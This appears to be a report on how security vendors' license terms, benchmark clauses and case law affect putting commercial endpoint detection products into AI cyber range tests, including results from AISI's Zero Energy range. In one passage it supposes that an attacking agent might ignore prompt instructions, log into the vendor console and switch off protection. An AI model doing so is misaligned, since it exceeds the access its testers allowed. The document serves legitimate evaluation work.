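# License terms and cooperation agreements for using commercial security products in AI cyber range tests

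## Why tests of AI attackers use commercial security products, and which contracts apply

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people can run and measure attacks without harming real systems. AI assessors are organizations or teams that test what AI models can do, such as government institutes, contractors and AI developers' own teams. They use ranges to find out how far an AI agent can get into a company's network on its own. An agent here is a language model that issues commands and reads the results until it reaches a goal or uses up its budget. Assessors increasingly want the range to include the detection software that companies buy for their real networks, because a result against an undefended network may not hold for a defended one.

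Vendors of commercial security products write their contracts for customers who want to protect their own computers. An assessor instead installs the product to attack it, repeats the attack many times, and publishes the results. Vendors' standard terms often forbid some of this, and they set their prices for a different pattern of use.

### What a detection product adds to a range

The Last Ones is a range without defences that belongs to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier AI models before and after release. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. One attempt by one agent is called a run. Each run takes place on its own range copy, a separate instance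 of the network, and many copies can operate at once. The score is the number of steps the agent completes, regardless of whether its activity would set off alarms.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software sits on each machine and records activity such as which programs start and where they connect. It raises an alert when the activity resembles an attack, and can kill a program or cut the machine off from the network. The software often sends its records, called telemetry, to the vendor's cloud. With EDR in the range, an agent can fail because the software blocked it. The assessor also gets a timeline of what a defender could have seen at each step, which is useful even when the agent's attack succeeds.

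A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many sources, searches them together and raises alerts on combinations of events. A login with a stolen password, for example, may look suspicious only when another log shows the same account in use somewhere else a minute earlier. Elastic's *Extended Detection & Response (XDR)* describes log management and event correlation as the SIEM part of the company's security product, which also takes in data from the endpoint tools of CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Microsoft. In a test, the SIEM shows whether the traces an attacker leaves in separate logs can be connected and detected as one intrusion. In companies with a security operations centre (SOC), its staff read the alerts and respond.

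Open-source tools can do part of this work, and the most advanced published test frameworks had relied on them. Open-source tools such as Wazuh and Velociraptor follow rules that an operator sets. Prinos and Brush (2026) explain in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* that tests with such tools miss the automated components that the leading commercial products also include. These components isolate machines or contain user accounts without waiting for an operator, using logic that vendors do not disclose.

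Prinos and Brush, who work at the security firm Horizon3.ai, were evaluating AI agents that configure defences. They put Microsoft Defender XDR into an eight-host lab and attacked it repeatedly with their company's automated penetration tester. In early trials, Defender contained user accounts, isolated machines and stopped attempts to steal credentials before they could produce any data. Several consecutive runs produced almost no data. Unresolved alerts from earlier runs had piled up and pushed the machines into a high-risk category, so Defender automatically disrupted the next attack. The researchers added a clean-up stage after every experiment, but someone still had to release the contained user accounts by hand in Microsoft's portal.

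An assessor who compares models by success rate needs every run to be the same test. A commercial EDR can make later runs differ from earlier ones unless somebody resets it, and testers would never have found this problem in a range with only rule-based tools. Prinos and Brush also found that Microsoft had designed the telemetry for SOC analysts rather than for measurement. They had to pull extra logs from each machine because some events did not reliably reach the central query system.

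A commercial product does not necessarily make a range much harder. Prinos and Brush cite an earlier study by Karantzas and Patsakis, who ran four attack scenarios against eleven commercial EDR products and found that most of the products neither blocked nor logged most of the attacks. How well a given product performs against an AI agent has to be tested, and vendors' terms tend to restrict this kind of performance result.

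### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because AISI's ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling and did not penalise the model for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI also warned that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing the strongest models from one another, and said it would work on ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. By May it had already received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both of the institute's ranges.

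AI developers' own safety rules created a second need for defended ranges. OpenAI gives its top cyber capability rating, "Critical", to a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Success on an undefended range cannot meet either criterion. What counts as hardened is a matter of judgment, but a network without the detection software that companies commonly buy is a weak candidate.

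A September test by Irregular, a private assessor, gives some idea of how much defences might matter. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model averaged 100% on individual challenges in both network attack simulation and vulnerability research, compared with 94% and 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, presumably the skill that a detection product tests most directly, the new model scored 52% and the old one 51%. Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

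### The Zero Energy test

Less than three months later, AISI reported success against a target that it did call hardened. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest range to date, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no route planted for the agent to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's public authority on computer security, helped review its architecture.

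The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its three separate Active Directory forests, which are self-contained domains of accounts and permissions under Microsoft's management system, one each for the corporate network, management and research. Its defences include endpoint protection, a single login system shared across services, a separate workstation that administrators must use for privileged work, and signed or encrypted internal network traffic. The agent started with network access but no login credentials, on a machine running Kali Linux, a system that comes with attack tools. Its goal was to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain.

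GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, consumed 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429; an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

Those sums cover model usage but not the cost of the security software. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours do not fit into four days one after another, so several copies of the range must have been running at the same time. This could affect the software cost, because a vendor that charges by device may count every machine in every copy.

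The published accounts do not make clear which endpoint product the range contained. Zorz, who covers AISI's technical report in some detail, writes only "endpoint protection", which could mean a commercial EDR, an open-source tool or the antivirus software that comes with Windows. Constantin names no product, and neither does Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The more serious gap for studying detection is that the range had no SOC and no human or AI responder. The endpoint software could act automatically, but nobody followed up on alerts as a real team might have. A security team would have nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra at the median of 42.6 hours, but less than one day at 15.4 hours. It is uncertain whether a team would have used that time well. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of alert logs in which analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000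 alerts a day, of which 0.01% belonged to true attacks. Even without a human team, an assessor with EDR telemetry could report the time of the first serious alert next to the time of the final break-in, but the accounts of Zero Energy include no such figure.

Other caveats concern the test setting. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. It also had to turn off Windows virtualization-based security, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets, because it worked poorly on the range's nested virtual machines. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud identity provider and no real users. A router misconfiguration let the agent spoof connections from inside the range and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This route also bypassed any detection software on those machines.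 In the next version, AISI plans to have separate starting points, one outside the network and one from an existing foothold. However, AISI describes the current results as a minimum, since better tooling around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve them.

Zero Energy therefore addresses part of the April caveat, because the models beat a network with stronger controls and some automatic protection. We still don't know whether they could do it unnoticed. To measure that, an assessor needs a detection product whose behaviour it is allowed to study and describe in public.

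### The parties and their contracts

Such a test involves an assessor, an AI developer that supplies the model, often a range builder that constructs the network, and a security vendor that supplies the detection product. In Zero Energy, AISI was the assessor, OpenAI the developer and SpecterOps the range builder. One organisation can fill two roles, as when a developer's own team does the assessing, and the parties may have other business with each other. SpecterOps, which sells ranges for AI models, signed OpenAI's call for collective cyber defence in August (Frank, 2026, *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*). On 5 November, five days before AISI began to test GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. Neither tie is evidence against the result, but an assessor who passes a vendor's confidential material to a range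 builder should know who else the builder works with.

The use of the product is governed by the vendor's standard terms, a contract offered to every customer under a name such as end-user license agreement or subscription agreement. The terms determine where and for what purpose the customer may install the software, and what the customer may disclose about its performance. If the range builder holds the license, the builder is the customer, and the assessor may do only what the terms allow a third party to do.

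A separate contract, the access agreement between the AI developer and the assessor, covers secrecy about the model. It would normally specify who may see the model's output, how long the assessor must keep quiet about an unreleased model, and what the developer may read before publication. The press coverage of Zero Energy does not give the terms AISI and OpenAI agreed. A contract between the assessor and the range builder can specify who buys the licenses and who may reuse the range. A developer that tests its own model in-house needs no access agreement, but the vendor's terms still apply to it.

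Telemetry can bring the product contract into conflict with the secrecy contract. An EDR product records the commands that the agent runs. If those records go to the vendor's cloud, a company outside the access agreement receives a detailed trace of what an unreleased model can do, possibly including unpublished attack techniques. The assessor could comply with the vendor's terms and still break its promise to the developer. Cutting the range off from the internet prevents the leak, and AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs. But a product that depends on the vendor's cloud for part of its detection may then work badly or not at all, which makes the test less realistic, and realism was the reason for buying the product. AISI acknowledged, in a passage that Zorz quotes, that most organisations rely on cloud-based security tools.

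Cost and vendor reluctance are the first obstacles, and much smaller labs face them too. In *Improving Your Simple Windows Domain for Offensive Testing*, Palk (2026) wrote in July that a proper EDR is hard to get for a lab because it costs money and some vendors may not want customers to build an environment for learning to evade their product. Palk, a consultant at the security-testing firm Red Siege, was giving a practitioner's impression and named no vendor. Palk's workaround was a free Elastic product that a lab can host itself. An AI assessor probably has more money than a practice lab, but it also asks more of the vendor because it wants to publish.

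The assessor first checks what the vendor's standard terms forbid and whether a court would enforce them. It then chooses a way to obtain a product and estimates the cost across all range copies and runs. If the standard terms still prevent the test or the publication, the assessor has to find out what the vendor would want in return for cooperating, and negotiate a research license that permits both.

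## Reading a vendor's standard terms before a test

Vendors often spread their restrictions over several documents. SentinelOne's *Solutions Addendum*, in its version of 14 May 2026, lists what customers may not do with the company's endpoint product. SentinelOne's master subscription agreement, last revised on 8 October 2026, defines confidential information, sets the rules for trials and fixes the customer's liability for breaking the addendum's restrictions. Somebody who read only the master agreement would conclude that SentinelOne has no benchmark clause, the usual name for a term that restricts testing a product or disclosing the results. (Such terms are also called DeWitt clauses, after the database researcher David DeWitt.)

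An assessor has to collect every document that applies before reading any of them closely. Buying through a reseller or a web shop does not avoid the vendor's terms. CrowdStrike applies its own terms and conditions to reseller orders, and its *Online Order and Payment Terms* add a second contract for online purchases. Under CrowdStrike's terms, downloading or installing the product counts as acceptance, so an engineer who sets up a range may commit the organisation before a lawyer has read the terms.

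### A reading order

1. Save a dated copy of each document. SentinelOne may amend its master agreement at will, and a customer who keeps using the product accepts the change. The company's revision list has nine entries for June 2026, eight of them within ten minutes of one another.
2. Read the definitions before the restrictions. CrowdStrike's definition of "Product", for example, includes the detections that the software generates, so a restriction on the product also restricts its alerts.
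3. Find the internal-use limit, a term that allows use only for the customer's own purposes. Some limits cover the customer's business in general, and others only its security.
4. Find the benchmark clause, and search for more than the word "benchmark". SentinelOne's current addendum restricts both testing and disclosure without using it. "Performance", "efficacy", "stress", "analysis", "publish" and "disclose" are better search terms.
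5. Check whether the definition of confidential information covers what the customer learns by using the product. If it does, it can work as a second benchmark clause.
6. List every organisation that will operate the product or see its screens, and compare each one with the definitions of contractor and competitor.
7. Read the trial terms separately. A free trial usually comes with all the ordinary restrictions and a few more.
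8. Search for "malware", "circumvent" and "unauthorized", then for "AI", "machine learning", "train" and "development".
9. Find out which restrictions outlast the contract, and who at the vendor has the power to waive them.

### What CrowdStrike clearly forbids

CrowdStrike's main terms, which cover its Falcon EDR platform, carry no date. Its terms for US federal buyers (CrowdStrike, 2022) and for a British government marketplace (CrowdStrike, 2024) define a contractor in nearly the same way as the main terms. In the web version, CrowdStrike still promises to comply with the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer scheme that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. Much of the wording is probably older than any AI agent that could take over a network, which helps explain why parts of it fit a range test awkwardly.

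The internal-use limit is a bigger obstacle than the benchmark clause. CrowdStrike licenses Falcon solely for "Internal Use", which it defines as the customer's "own internal information security purposes". The definition excludes use for the benefit of anyone other than the customer and its affiliates. It also excludes use "for the development of any product or service", even when only the customer benefits.

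Almost every kind of AI assessor runs into one of these exclusions. A government institute wants to know what a model could do to other people's networks. A private assessor works for a client, usually the AI developer. A developer that tests its own model does so for itself, but it uses the results to make decisions about training, safeguards and release, which is hard to distinguish from product development. The best case for internal use would be a developer or institute that rebuilds part of its own corporate network to check whether its own defences would stop the agent. That is a real security purpose, but a much narrower project than comparing models on a standard range.

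Section 3.3(ix), the benchmark clause, bars the customer from conducting "any stress tests, competitive benchmarking or analysis" and from publishing "any performance data" of the product. The ban on publishing covers a report that names Falcon and gives its detection rate or the time until its first alert. The customer may compare Falcon with other products, but only for Internal Use. Section 13 keeps all the restrictions in Section 3.3 in force after the agreement ends.

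Section 3.3(i) forbids the customer to let a competitor use or view the product or its documentation, or to have a competitor host or manage the product. CrowdStrike defines a competitor as anyone in the business of internet security products or services that are similar to its own or compete with them. This definition covers rival EDR vendors. It may also cover range builders that sell penetration testing, because CrowdStrike's own professional services include penetration tests and tabletop exercises. AI developers that sell security tools should also check the definition, since an assessor who shows them Falcon's alerts may be showing them to a competitor.

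A trial does not avoid these terms. CrowdStrike has to approve it, either side can end it at any time by email, and Section 3.1 limits it to Internal Use by the customer's own employees. This rules out an outside range builder, although a paying customer may bring in contractors who work solely on its behalf and under a duty of confidentiality.

The agent also may not attack CrowdStrike itself. Falcon is a cloud service, and section 3.3(vi) bars attempts to gain unauthorised access to the product or its related systems. A capable agent that finds the security console might well try to log in and switch off protection, as a human attacker would. The assessor has to block access to the console technically, because the agent may not follow an instruction in the prompt.

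### What is only arguable

None of the terms in the benchmark clause is defined. In software engineering, a stress test usually means overloading a system to see when it fails. One agent working through a network for fifteen hours does not obviously do that, but fifty agents attacking fifty range copies that report to one cloud account might. The phrase "competitive benchmarking or analysis" is also ambiguous. If "competitive" applies to both nouns, the clause covers only comparisons between rival products or comparisons made for a rival's benefit. If it applies only to "benchmarking", the clause bars the customer from analysing Falcon's behaviour at all, and ordinary alert tuning would be a breach. The narrower reading seems more sensible, but an assessor would not want a year's work to depend on it.

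It is also unclear whether a result about the AI model is "performance data" about the product. Suppose an institute reports that a model took over the network in four of ten runs with a commercial EDR installed. The figure measures the model, but it also shows that the EDR failed to stop four attacks. If the institute also publishes the result without EDR, readers can subtract one figure from the other to estimate how much the product helped. Leaving out the product's name makes it harder to connect the figure with Falcon and probably makes a complaint less likely, but the clause has no exception for unnamed products.

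Section 3.3(vii) of CrowdStrike's terms prohibits using Falcon to circumvent the security of another party's network, to develop malware, or to steal or destroy data. This does not seem to forbid a range test, because the clause restricts what the customer uses Falcon for, and in the test the agent attacks while Falcon defends. If the assessor controls the range, the network also does not belong to another party. CrowdStrike plainly expects some customers to try Falcon on live malware, since it has a separate term for the malware samples it supplies during trials, with a warning to keep them off production systems.

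The argument weakens when the agent can see the product's reactions. If an agent writes a malicious program, sees Falcon block it, changes the code and tries again, it is using Falcon to test malware. An assessor can lower this risk by hiding alerts and console output from the agent, though the agent will still notice when one of its programs stops running.

Section 3.3(vi) also bans circumventing the product's "functions", which is easy to overlook but creates a related problem. Attackers routinely try to disable or evade EDR software, and an assessor would want to measure how well the agent does it. The wording appears between bans on reverse engineering and unauthorised access, so CrowdStrike may have meant license checks and access controls, but read literally it covers evading detection. An assessor who instructs the agent to evade Falcon is in a worse position than one who only gives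 it a goal, because the instruction shows intent.

CrowdStrike's confidentiality section also protects non-public information that the customer should reasonably recognise as confidential, however the customer obtained it. Undocumented detection behaviour could qualify, but it is doubtful that the time of an alert alone could. The section allows disclosures that the law requires, which might help a public body facing a freedom-of-information request, but the benchmark clause has no such exception.

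Even a doubtful breach can interrupt a test, because CrowdStrike may suspend access immediately when a customer breaks any restriction in Section 3.3, after reasonable efforts to give notice where circumstances allow. A suspension partway through a set of runs would leave the assessor with results from two different ranges, one where the sensor had its cloud service and one where it did not.

### How other contracts compare

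CrowdStrike has separate terms for customers who have the Falcon sensor on their machines but no other agreement covering it, for instance because a service provider installed it. These terms repeat the benchmark clause, with an exception for comparisons that serve "legitimate purchase evaluation decisions" and Internal Use. They also exclude any party with "interests or intentions adverse to CrowdStrike". An assessor that plans to publish ways to bypass the sensor could have trouble showing that its intentions are not adverse, even if the work would eventually improve the product.

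The terms for CrowdStrike's self-hosted log product, Humio, are a little looser. They allow its use for log management as well as security, and have no equivalent of the ban on malware development and data theft. Because the customer runs the software itself, the logs of an unreleased model's attack can stay inside the range. The benchmark clause and the exclusion of product development are the same, however. The terms also forbid copying the software, except for one backup, whereas Falcon's terms expressly allow multiple copies of the sensor, up to the number ordered. An assessor who clones a whole range, including its log server, would need the Humio order to permit every clone, or could send the logs from all range copies to one server.

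SentinelOne's terms allow a wider range of purposes than CrowdStrike's. SentinelOne licenses its platform in support of the customer's "internal business and security and operations", and an AI assessor could argue that testing models is its internal business. But the addendum removes most of this difference. Customers may not probe or test the platform's efficacy, or take any action to circumvent it, unless they do so in coordination with SentinelOne while considering a subscription. That exception is a poor fit for an assessor who has already bought the product. The addendum also bars customers from using the platform to "test for any viruses", which is an odd restriction for a malware detector if taken literally.

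SentinelOne also restricts disclosure more tightly. CrowdStrike's clause covers publication, which at least does not include a private report to the AI developer. SentinelOne forbids disclosing performance information or analysis to any third party, so even a confidential report would break its terms. Trials last up to 30 days under the same restrictions, and SentinelOne's sample malware kit is for use under the company's direction. A breach also carries more financial risk, because SentinelOne exempts breaches of the restrictions from its usual liability cap of six months of fees, although the agreement still rules out claims for lost profits and goodwill.

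Microsoft's license terms for the Defender application do not forbid testing, but they do forbid using the software to create or propagate malware, and disclosing benchmark results to third parties without Microsoft's prior written approval. These terms may not apply where an organisation has its own agreement with Microsoft, as most buyers of the enterprise product, Defender for Endpoint, would. Those buyers should look in Microsoft's Product Terms. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes*, the company moved its Defender licensing terms to a separate page on 15 September 2026 without changing anyone's rights.

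Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, runs on the Azure cloud. Azure services fall under Microsoft's general terms for online services, plus Azure-specific limits such as a ban on resale. A February 2025 copy of Microsoft's *For Online Services*, which the company has since amended, contains an acceptable use policy with eight prohibitions, including trying to gain unauthorised access to any network or account, distributing malware, and using the service in a way that could harm it. None of the eight prohibits publishing test results. The Azure terms or the customer's own licensing agreement could still contain a benchmark clause, so the policy alone does not establish that a Sentinel test is allowed. The ban on unauthorised access should not stop an agent from attacking machines whose owner has agreed to it, but it would apply if the agent left the range and tried to break into Microsoft's cloud.

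Palo Alto Networks, Splunk and Elastic sell competing products under their own contracts. An assessor who prefers one of these products has to read its terms separately, because they can't be inferred from CrowdStrike's or SentinelOne's. This includes the free Elastic product that Palk used in place of a commercial EDR, since free software has license terms too.

| Contract | Version | Testing | Disclosing results | Permitted purpose |
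|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, Falcon platform | Undated | No stress tests or competitive benchmarking; comparison for internal use allowed | No publishing of performance data | Own information security |
| CrowdStrike, Falcon sensor | Undated | As above, but allowed comparisons must also serve purchase decisions | No publishing of performance data | Own information security |
| CrowdStrike, self-hosted log product | Undated | Same as Falcon platform | No publishing of performance data | Own log management or information security |
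| SentinelOne, endpoint platform | 14 May 2026 (addendum); 8 October 2026 (master agreement) | No efficacy tests, except with SentinelOne before a purchase | No disclosure of performance information to any third party | Internal business, security and operations |
| Microsoft, Defender application | Undated | No ban on testing | Benchmark results need prior written approval | No internal-use limit; no leasing or sharing |
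| Microsoft, online services in general | February 2025 copy, since amended | No unauthorised access, malware distribution or harm to the service | No ban in the acceptable use policy | Whatever the customer's licensing agreement permits |

### Five types of benchmark clause

The type of clause determines what an assessor has to ask for. The strictest clauses, such as SentinelOne's rule on efficacy testing and the first half of CrowdStrike's clause, ban the test itself. An assessor breaches such a clause as soon as it starts the first run, even if it never shares the results. The assessor therefore needs permission before installing anything.

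A ban on publishing results, like the one in the second half of CrowdStrike's clause, does not restrict the test itself. An assessor bound only by such a ban could run the test, use the results internally and negotiate about publication after seeing them. However, a vendor that learns its product did badly has less reason to agree than one that does not yet know.

Some vendors restrict disclosure by classifying test results as confidential information. A 2021 SentinelOne agreement, which the security company Red Canary passed on to its own customers, classified "any performance data, benchmark results, and technical information" as SentinelOne's confidential information. It also banned publication outright, in nearly the same words as the current addendum. Today's master agreement no longer mentions benchmark results, but it treats information that the customer gains by using the product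 as confidential, which may include them. The duty of confidentiality in SentinelOne's terms generally ends three years after the agreement does, except for trade secrets, while the addendum's ban on disclosure outlasts the agreement and has no end date. If the parties disagree about whether a fact was confidential, the customer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that an exception applies.

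A consent clause, such as the one in the Defender application terms, lifts the ban if the vendor agrees. Microsoft sets no deadline for its answer and no grounds on which it must agree, so it can wait until the results are out of date. A slow answer is nearly as bad as a refusal for an assessor whose findings concern a model that may be superseded within months. The Defender terms also include an unusual rule for direct competitors, who may benchmark the software only if they waive, for Microsoft, any stricter benchmarking limits in their own terms.

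The most useful type for research is permission with conditions. The standard example is the license for Microsoft's .NET Framework, a platform for building and running software. Microsoft replaced the license's benchmark term with new testing terms, apparently in mid-2005, since a reader's comment under the notice announcing the change dates from July of that year. The new terms let anyone publish benchmark results without asking for approval, provided that they disclose what others need to replicate the test. This protects the vendor against careless or rigged comparisons, because it can repeat the test and show what went wrong.

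An AI assessor could not copy the .NET condition unchanged. Full replication details would include the network's layout, its planted weaknesses, the agent's tools and prompts, and the settings of the detection product. Publishing the layout would spoil the range for later models, which might train on it. The AI developer may also want to keep the prompts and any transcript of an unreleased model secret. Under a workable version, the assessor would probably give these details to the vendor in confidence and publish only a summary, for example the product version, the detection policy, the number of runs and the rule for deciding when an alert counts.

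### Terms on using output to train or test AI

Contracts have begun to restrict what customers may do with a product's output in AI work, though the clearest example comes from office software. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes*, the company added a term for Office and Microsoft 365 applications on 1 May 2026. It prohibits customers from developing, training, evaluating or improving AI models with output that bots or similar automation generate. Microsoft called this a clarification of existing intent.

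The word "evaluate" in Microsoft's clause could matter to a range. Realistic ranges contain office workstations, and their builders often write scripts that open documents and send emails so that the network looks in use. The attacking agent may read those emails or write its own. All of this is automated output, and the exercise is meant to evaluate an AI model. Microsoft also prohibits using such output to replicate the product's functionality, which suggests that it had in mind companies that use Office output to build a competing product. Still, an assessor with Office in its range should read the full clause in the Product Terms, because the summary is only a paraphrase.

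A vendor's terms may also restrict how customers use AI features inside security products. Since January 2026 the Microsoft 365 E5 subscription has included Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. Microsoft's online terms of February 2025 forbade customers from using its generative AI services for the express purpose of creating training data for AI with substantially similar functionality. If that rule covers Security Copilot, an assessor could probably use the assistant's incident summaries to help score a run, but should not train its own monitoring model on them. Microsoft revised its rules on AI output again on 15 November 2026, so the older wording is only a starting point.

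Neither CrowdStrike's main terms nor SentinelOne's two documents contain a specific rule on training or testing AI with the product's output. SentinelOne's master agreement discusses AI, but mainly to make customers responsible for checking what its AI features produce. Older, more general clauses still cover much of this use. CrowdStrike excludes "any product or service" from Internal Use, which would cover an AI model trained on Falcon's detections. SentinelOne bans use of its platform to build a competitive product, which would affect a developer that trains an AI defender on the platform's alerts but perhaps not one that trains a general-purpose model. SentinelOne also owns the detections and telemetry under its master agreement, so the customer cannot rely on owning the data.

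### One run under CrowdStrike's terms

In this example, a government institute wants to test an unreleased model on a range of 20 machines, with ten copies of the range running at once. It buys a Falcon subscription, hires a range builder that also sells penetration tests, and plans to name the product when it publishes the result. The verdicts below are based on CrowdStrike's main terms as written, without any negotiated exception.

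| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The institute orders Falcon for 200 endpoints | Permitted | A customer may install copies of the sensor up to the quantity ordered |
| The range builder installs and manages Falcon | Unclear, probably forbidden | Contractors may help only with Internal Use, and a penetration-testing firm may count as a competitor |
| The institute uses Falcon to measure what the model can do | Forbidden | The purpose is not the institute's own information security |
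| The agent attacks machines in the range | Unclear | It may be a "stress test"; the institute controls the network, so the agent does not attack another party |
| The agent rewrites malicious code until Falcon stops blocking it | Unclear, probably forbidden | Falcon helps to develop malware |
| The agent disables or evades the sensor | Unclear | It may "circumvent" the product's functions |
| The agent logs in to the Falcon console with a stolen password | Forbidden | Only the person assigned to an account may use it, and the access is unauthorised |
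| Staff compare Falcon's alerts with those of another EDR | Permitted only for the institute's own purchase or defence | The exception for comparisons covers Internal Use |
| The institute sends the AI developer a private report with alert times | Unclear | This is not publication, but the report benefits an outsider and may contain confidential information |
| The institute publishes the model's success rate without naming Falcon | Unclear | The figure may also be performance data about Falcon |
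| The institute publishes Falcon's time to first alert | Forbidden | It is performance data about the product |
| The institute trains a monitoring model on Falcon's detections | Forbidden | Internal Use excludes developing any product or service |

The first row is ambiguous because CrowdStrike defines an endpoint as any physical or virtual device and gives a "virtual machine image" as one example. Ten machines cloned from one image could count as one endpoint or as ten. The cautious reading is ten, and the institute should have the order state the number of endpoints.

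The third row is the most important because without a valid purpose, the license does not cover the test, however the doubts about stress tests and malware are resolved. An assessor who asked CrowdStrike only for permission to publish could get it and still have no right to run the test.

A different design could solve some of the other problems. The institute's own staff, instead of the range builder, could install the sensors. The range could also keep the agent from accessing the console or seeing alerts. These restrictions would make the test less realistic, because a real attacker who found the console would use it. No design change can solve the purpose problem, so the institute needs a written exception. An encouraging email from a sales representative would not be enough. Under Section 2.2, special terms in an order override the standard ones only if an authorised CrowdStrike signatory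 has signed the order and the terms expressly identify the parts they replace. For this run, those parts would include the definition of Internal Use and the benchmark clause.

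## Whether a ban on publishing test results can be enforced

An assessor who cannot get a written exception could still run the test and publish the results. This looks less risky from the court record than from the contracts. Judges ruled against the vendor in the two best-known US cases about benchmark clauses in security software. But neither judge decided whether a customer who has accepted an ordinary benchmark clause must obey it, so the main legal question remains open.

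### Where the clauses came from

The benchmark clause goes back to a University of Wisconsin comparison of database products. *Benchmarking Database Systems A Systematic Approach* (Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill, 1983) reports how long several named products took to run the same queries.

DeWitt writes in *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, a later account of the work, that Oracle was typically five times slower than its rivals INGRES and the IDM 500 on most queries that selected records. Without an index, one query that combined two tables took over five hours on both Oracle and the IDM 500, which used the same slow method, and about two minutes on the commercial version of INGRES.

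In that account, DeWitt says only that one company's chief executive repeatedly complained to the head of the department. In an interview with Dyck (2002), *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, he said the caller was Larry Ellison of Oracle, who told the department head, "You have to fire this guy", but the university did not. *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*, by Miller and Heymann, reports that Oracle changed its license in 1983. DeWitt recalled that other vendors soon followed.

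IBM was an exception, with a license that lets customers publish results if they disclose their full method, install the latest updates and follow IBM's tuning advice, as quoted in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*. The data company Databricks dropped its benchmark clause in 2021 and, in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), urged the rest of the industry to do the same.

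DeWitt thought the 1983 comparison mattered because it named the products. Vendors had to fix the weaknesses it exposed, and the large differences between products gradually disappeared. Afterwards the Wisconsin researchers became cautious and published tests that covered only one system at a time, which vendors ignored. Vendors may also ignore an AI assessor that leaves out their names to lower its legal risk.

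### What a vendor would have to prove

A vendor's obvious claim against an assessor who publishes test results is breach of contract. The vendor generally has to show that the assessor owed it an obligation, breached that obligation and caused damage.

It is usually easy to show that an assessor agreed not to publish test results. *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a study of online contract cases in California, explains that a "clickwrap" agreement becomes binding through an affirmative act such as a click. Standard terms are not invalid merely because the buyer cannot negotiate them. An assessor whose engineer clicked to accept the terms would struggle to deny agreeing to them.

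Damage is harder to prove. The vendor would have to show which sales it lost because of the report rather than because of its price, a competitor's new release or an earlier bad review. Its own contract may also limit what it can claim. SentinelOne's, for example, rules out claims for lost profits and goodwill, the most obvious losses from a bad test result.

A vendor may therefore care more about an injunction, a court order that stops publication. To get one before trial, it has to persuade a judge quickly that it will probably win and that money could not repair the harm. CrowdStrike asked for such an injunction in 2017 and was refused.

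### The firewall review and the New York ruling

The earlier case concerned Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software and a firewall called Gauntlet. The company put a notice on its disks and download page that listed "other rules and regulations" for installing the software. These rules prohibited customers from publishing reviews without the company's consent or disclosing benchmark results to anyone without its written approval.

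In 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion asked permission to include Gauntlet in a comparison of six firewalls. Network Associates refused, but the magazine tested the product anyway. When Gauntlet did poorly, the company protested and quoted the notice. It also demanded a retraction, which the magazine refused, according to Computerworld's *Judge orders Network Associates to revamp license agreement*.

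The dispute led New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, to investigate and then sue Network Associates. The company said it had never enforced the restriction or withheld consent for a review, and that it had stopped using the wording. Investigators found similar language still in use in January 2002.

Judge Marilyn Shafer ruled for the state in *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc.* in January 2003. Her judgment depends on a mismatch between the license agreement in the box and the notice on the disk. The license did not restrict reviews and was, by its own terms, the entire agreement between the parties. The notice directed customers to read that license and then listed "other" rules. A customer who read both could reasonably conclude that the ban on reviews came from an outside authority such as the state. New York law required only that the wording could deceive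 people, so Spitzer did not have to find a customer who had been misled.

Shafer banned the notice and required Network Associates to tell the attorney general 30 days before it used any other language that restricted the publication of test results. She also ordered the company to count the copies it had sold with the notice, so that the court could later set a penalty. Spitzer had asked for 50 cents per copy.

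This ruling does not help much against a modern benchmark clause. Spitzer's office had argued that the restriction was illegal in itself, but *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (Richard Raysman, Peter Brown and David Crowell, 2003) points out that the court did not rule that it was. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne put their restrictions in the contract documents and present them as their own terms, so a customer who reads them is unlikely to mistake them for government rules. The order to notify the attorney general applied only to Network Associates.

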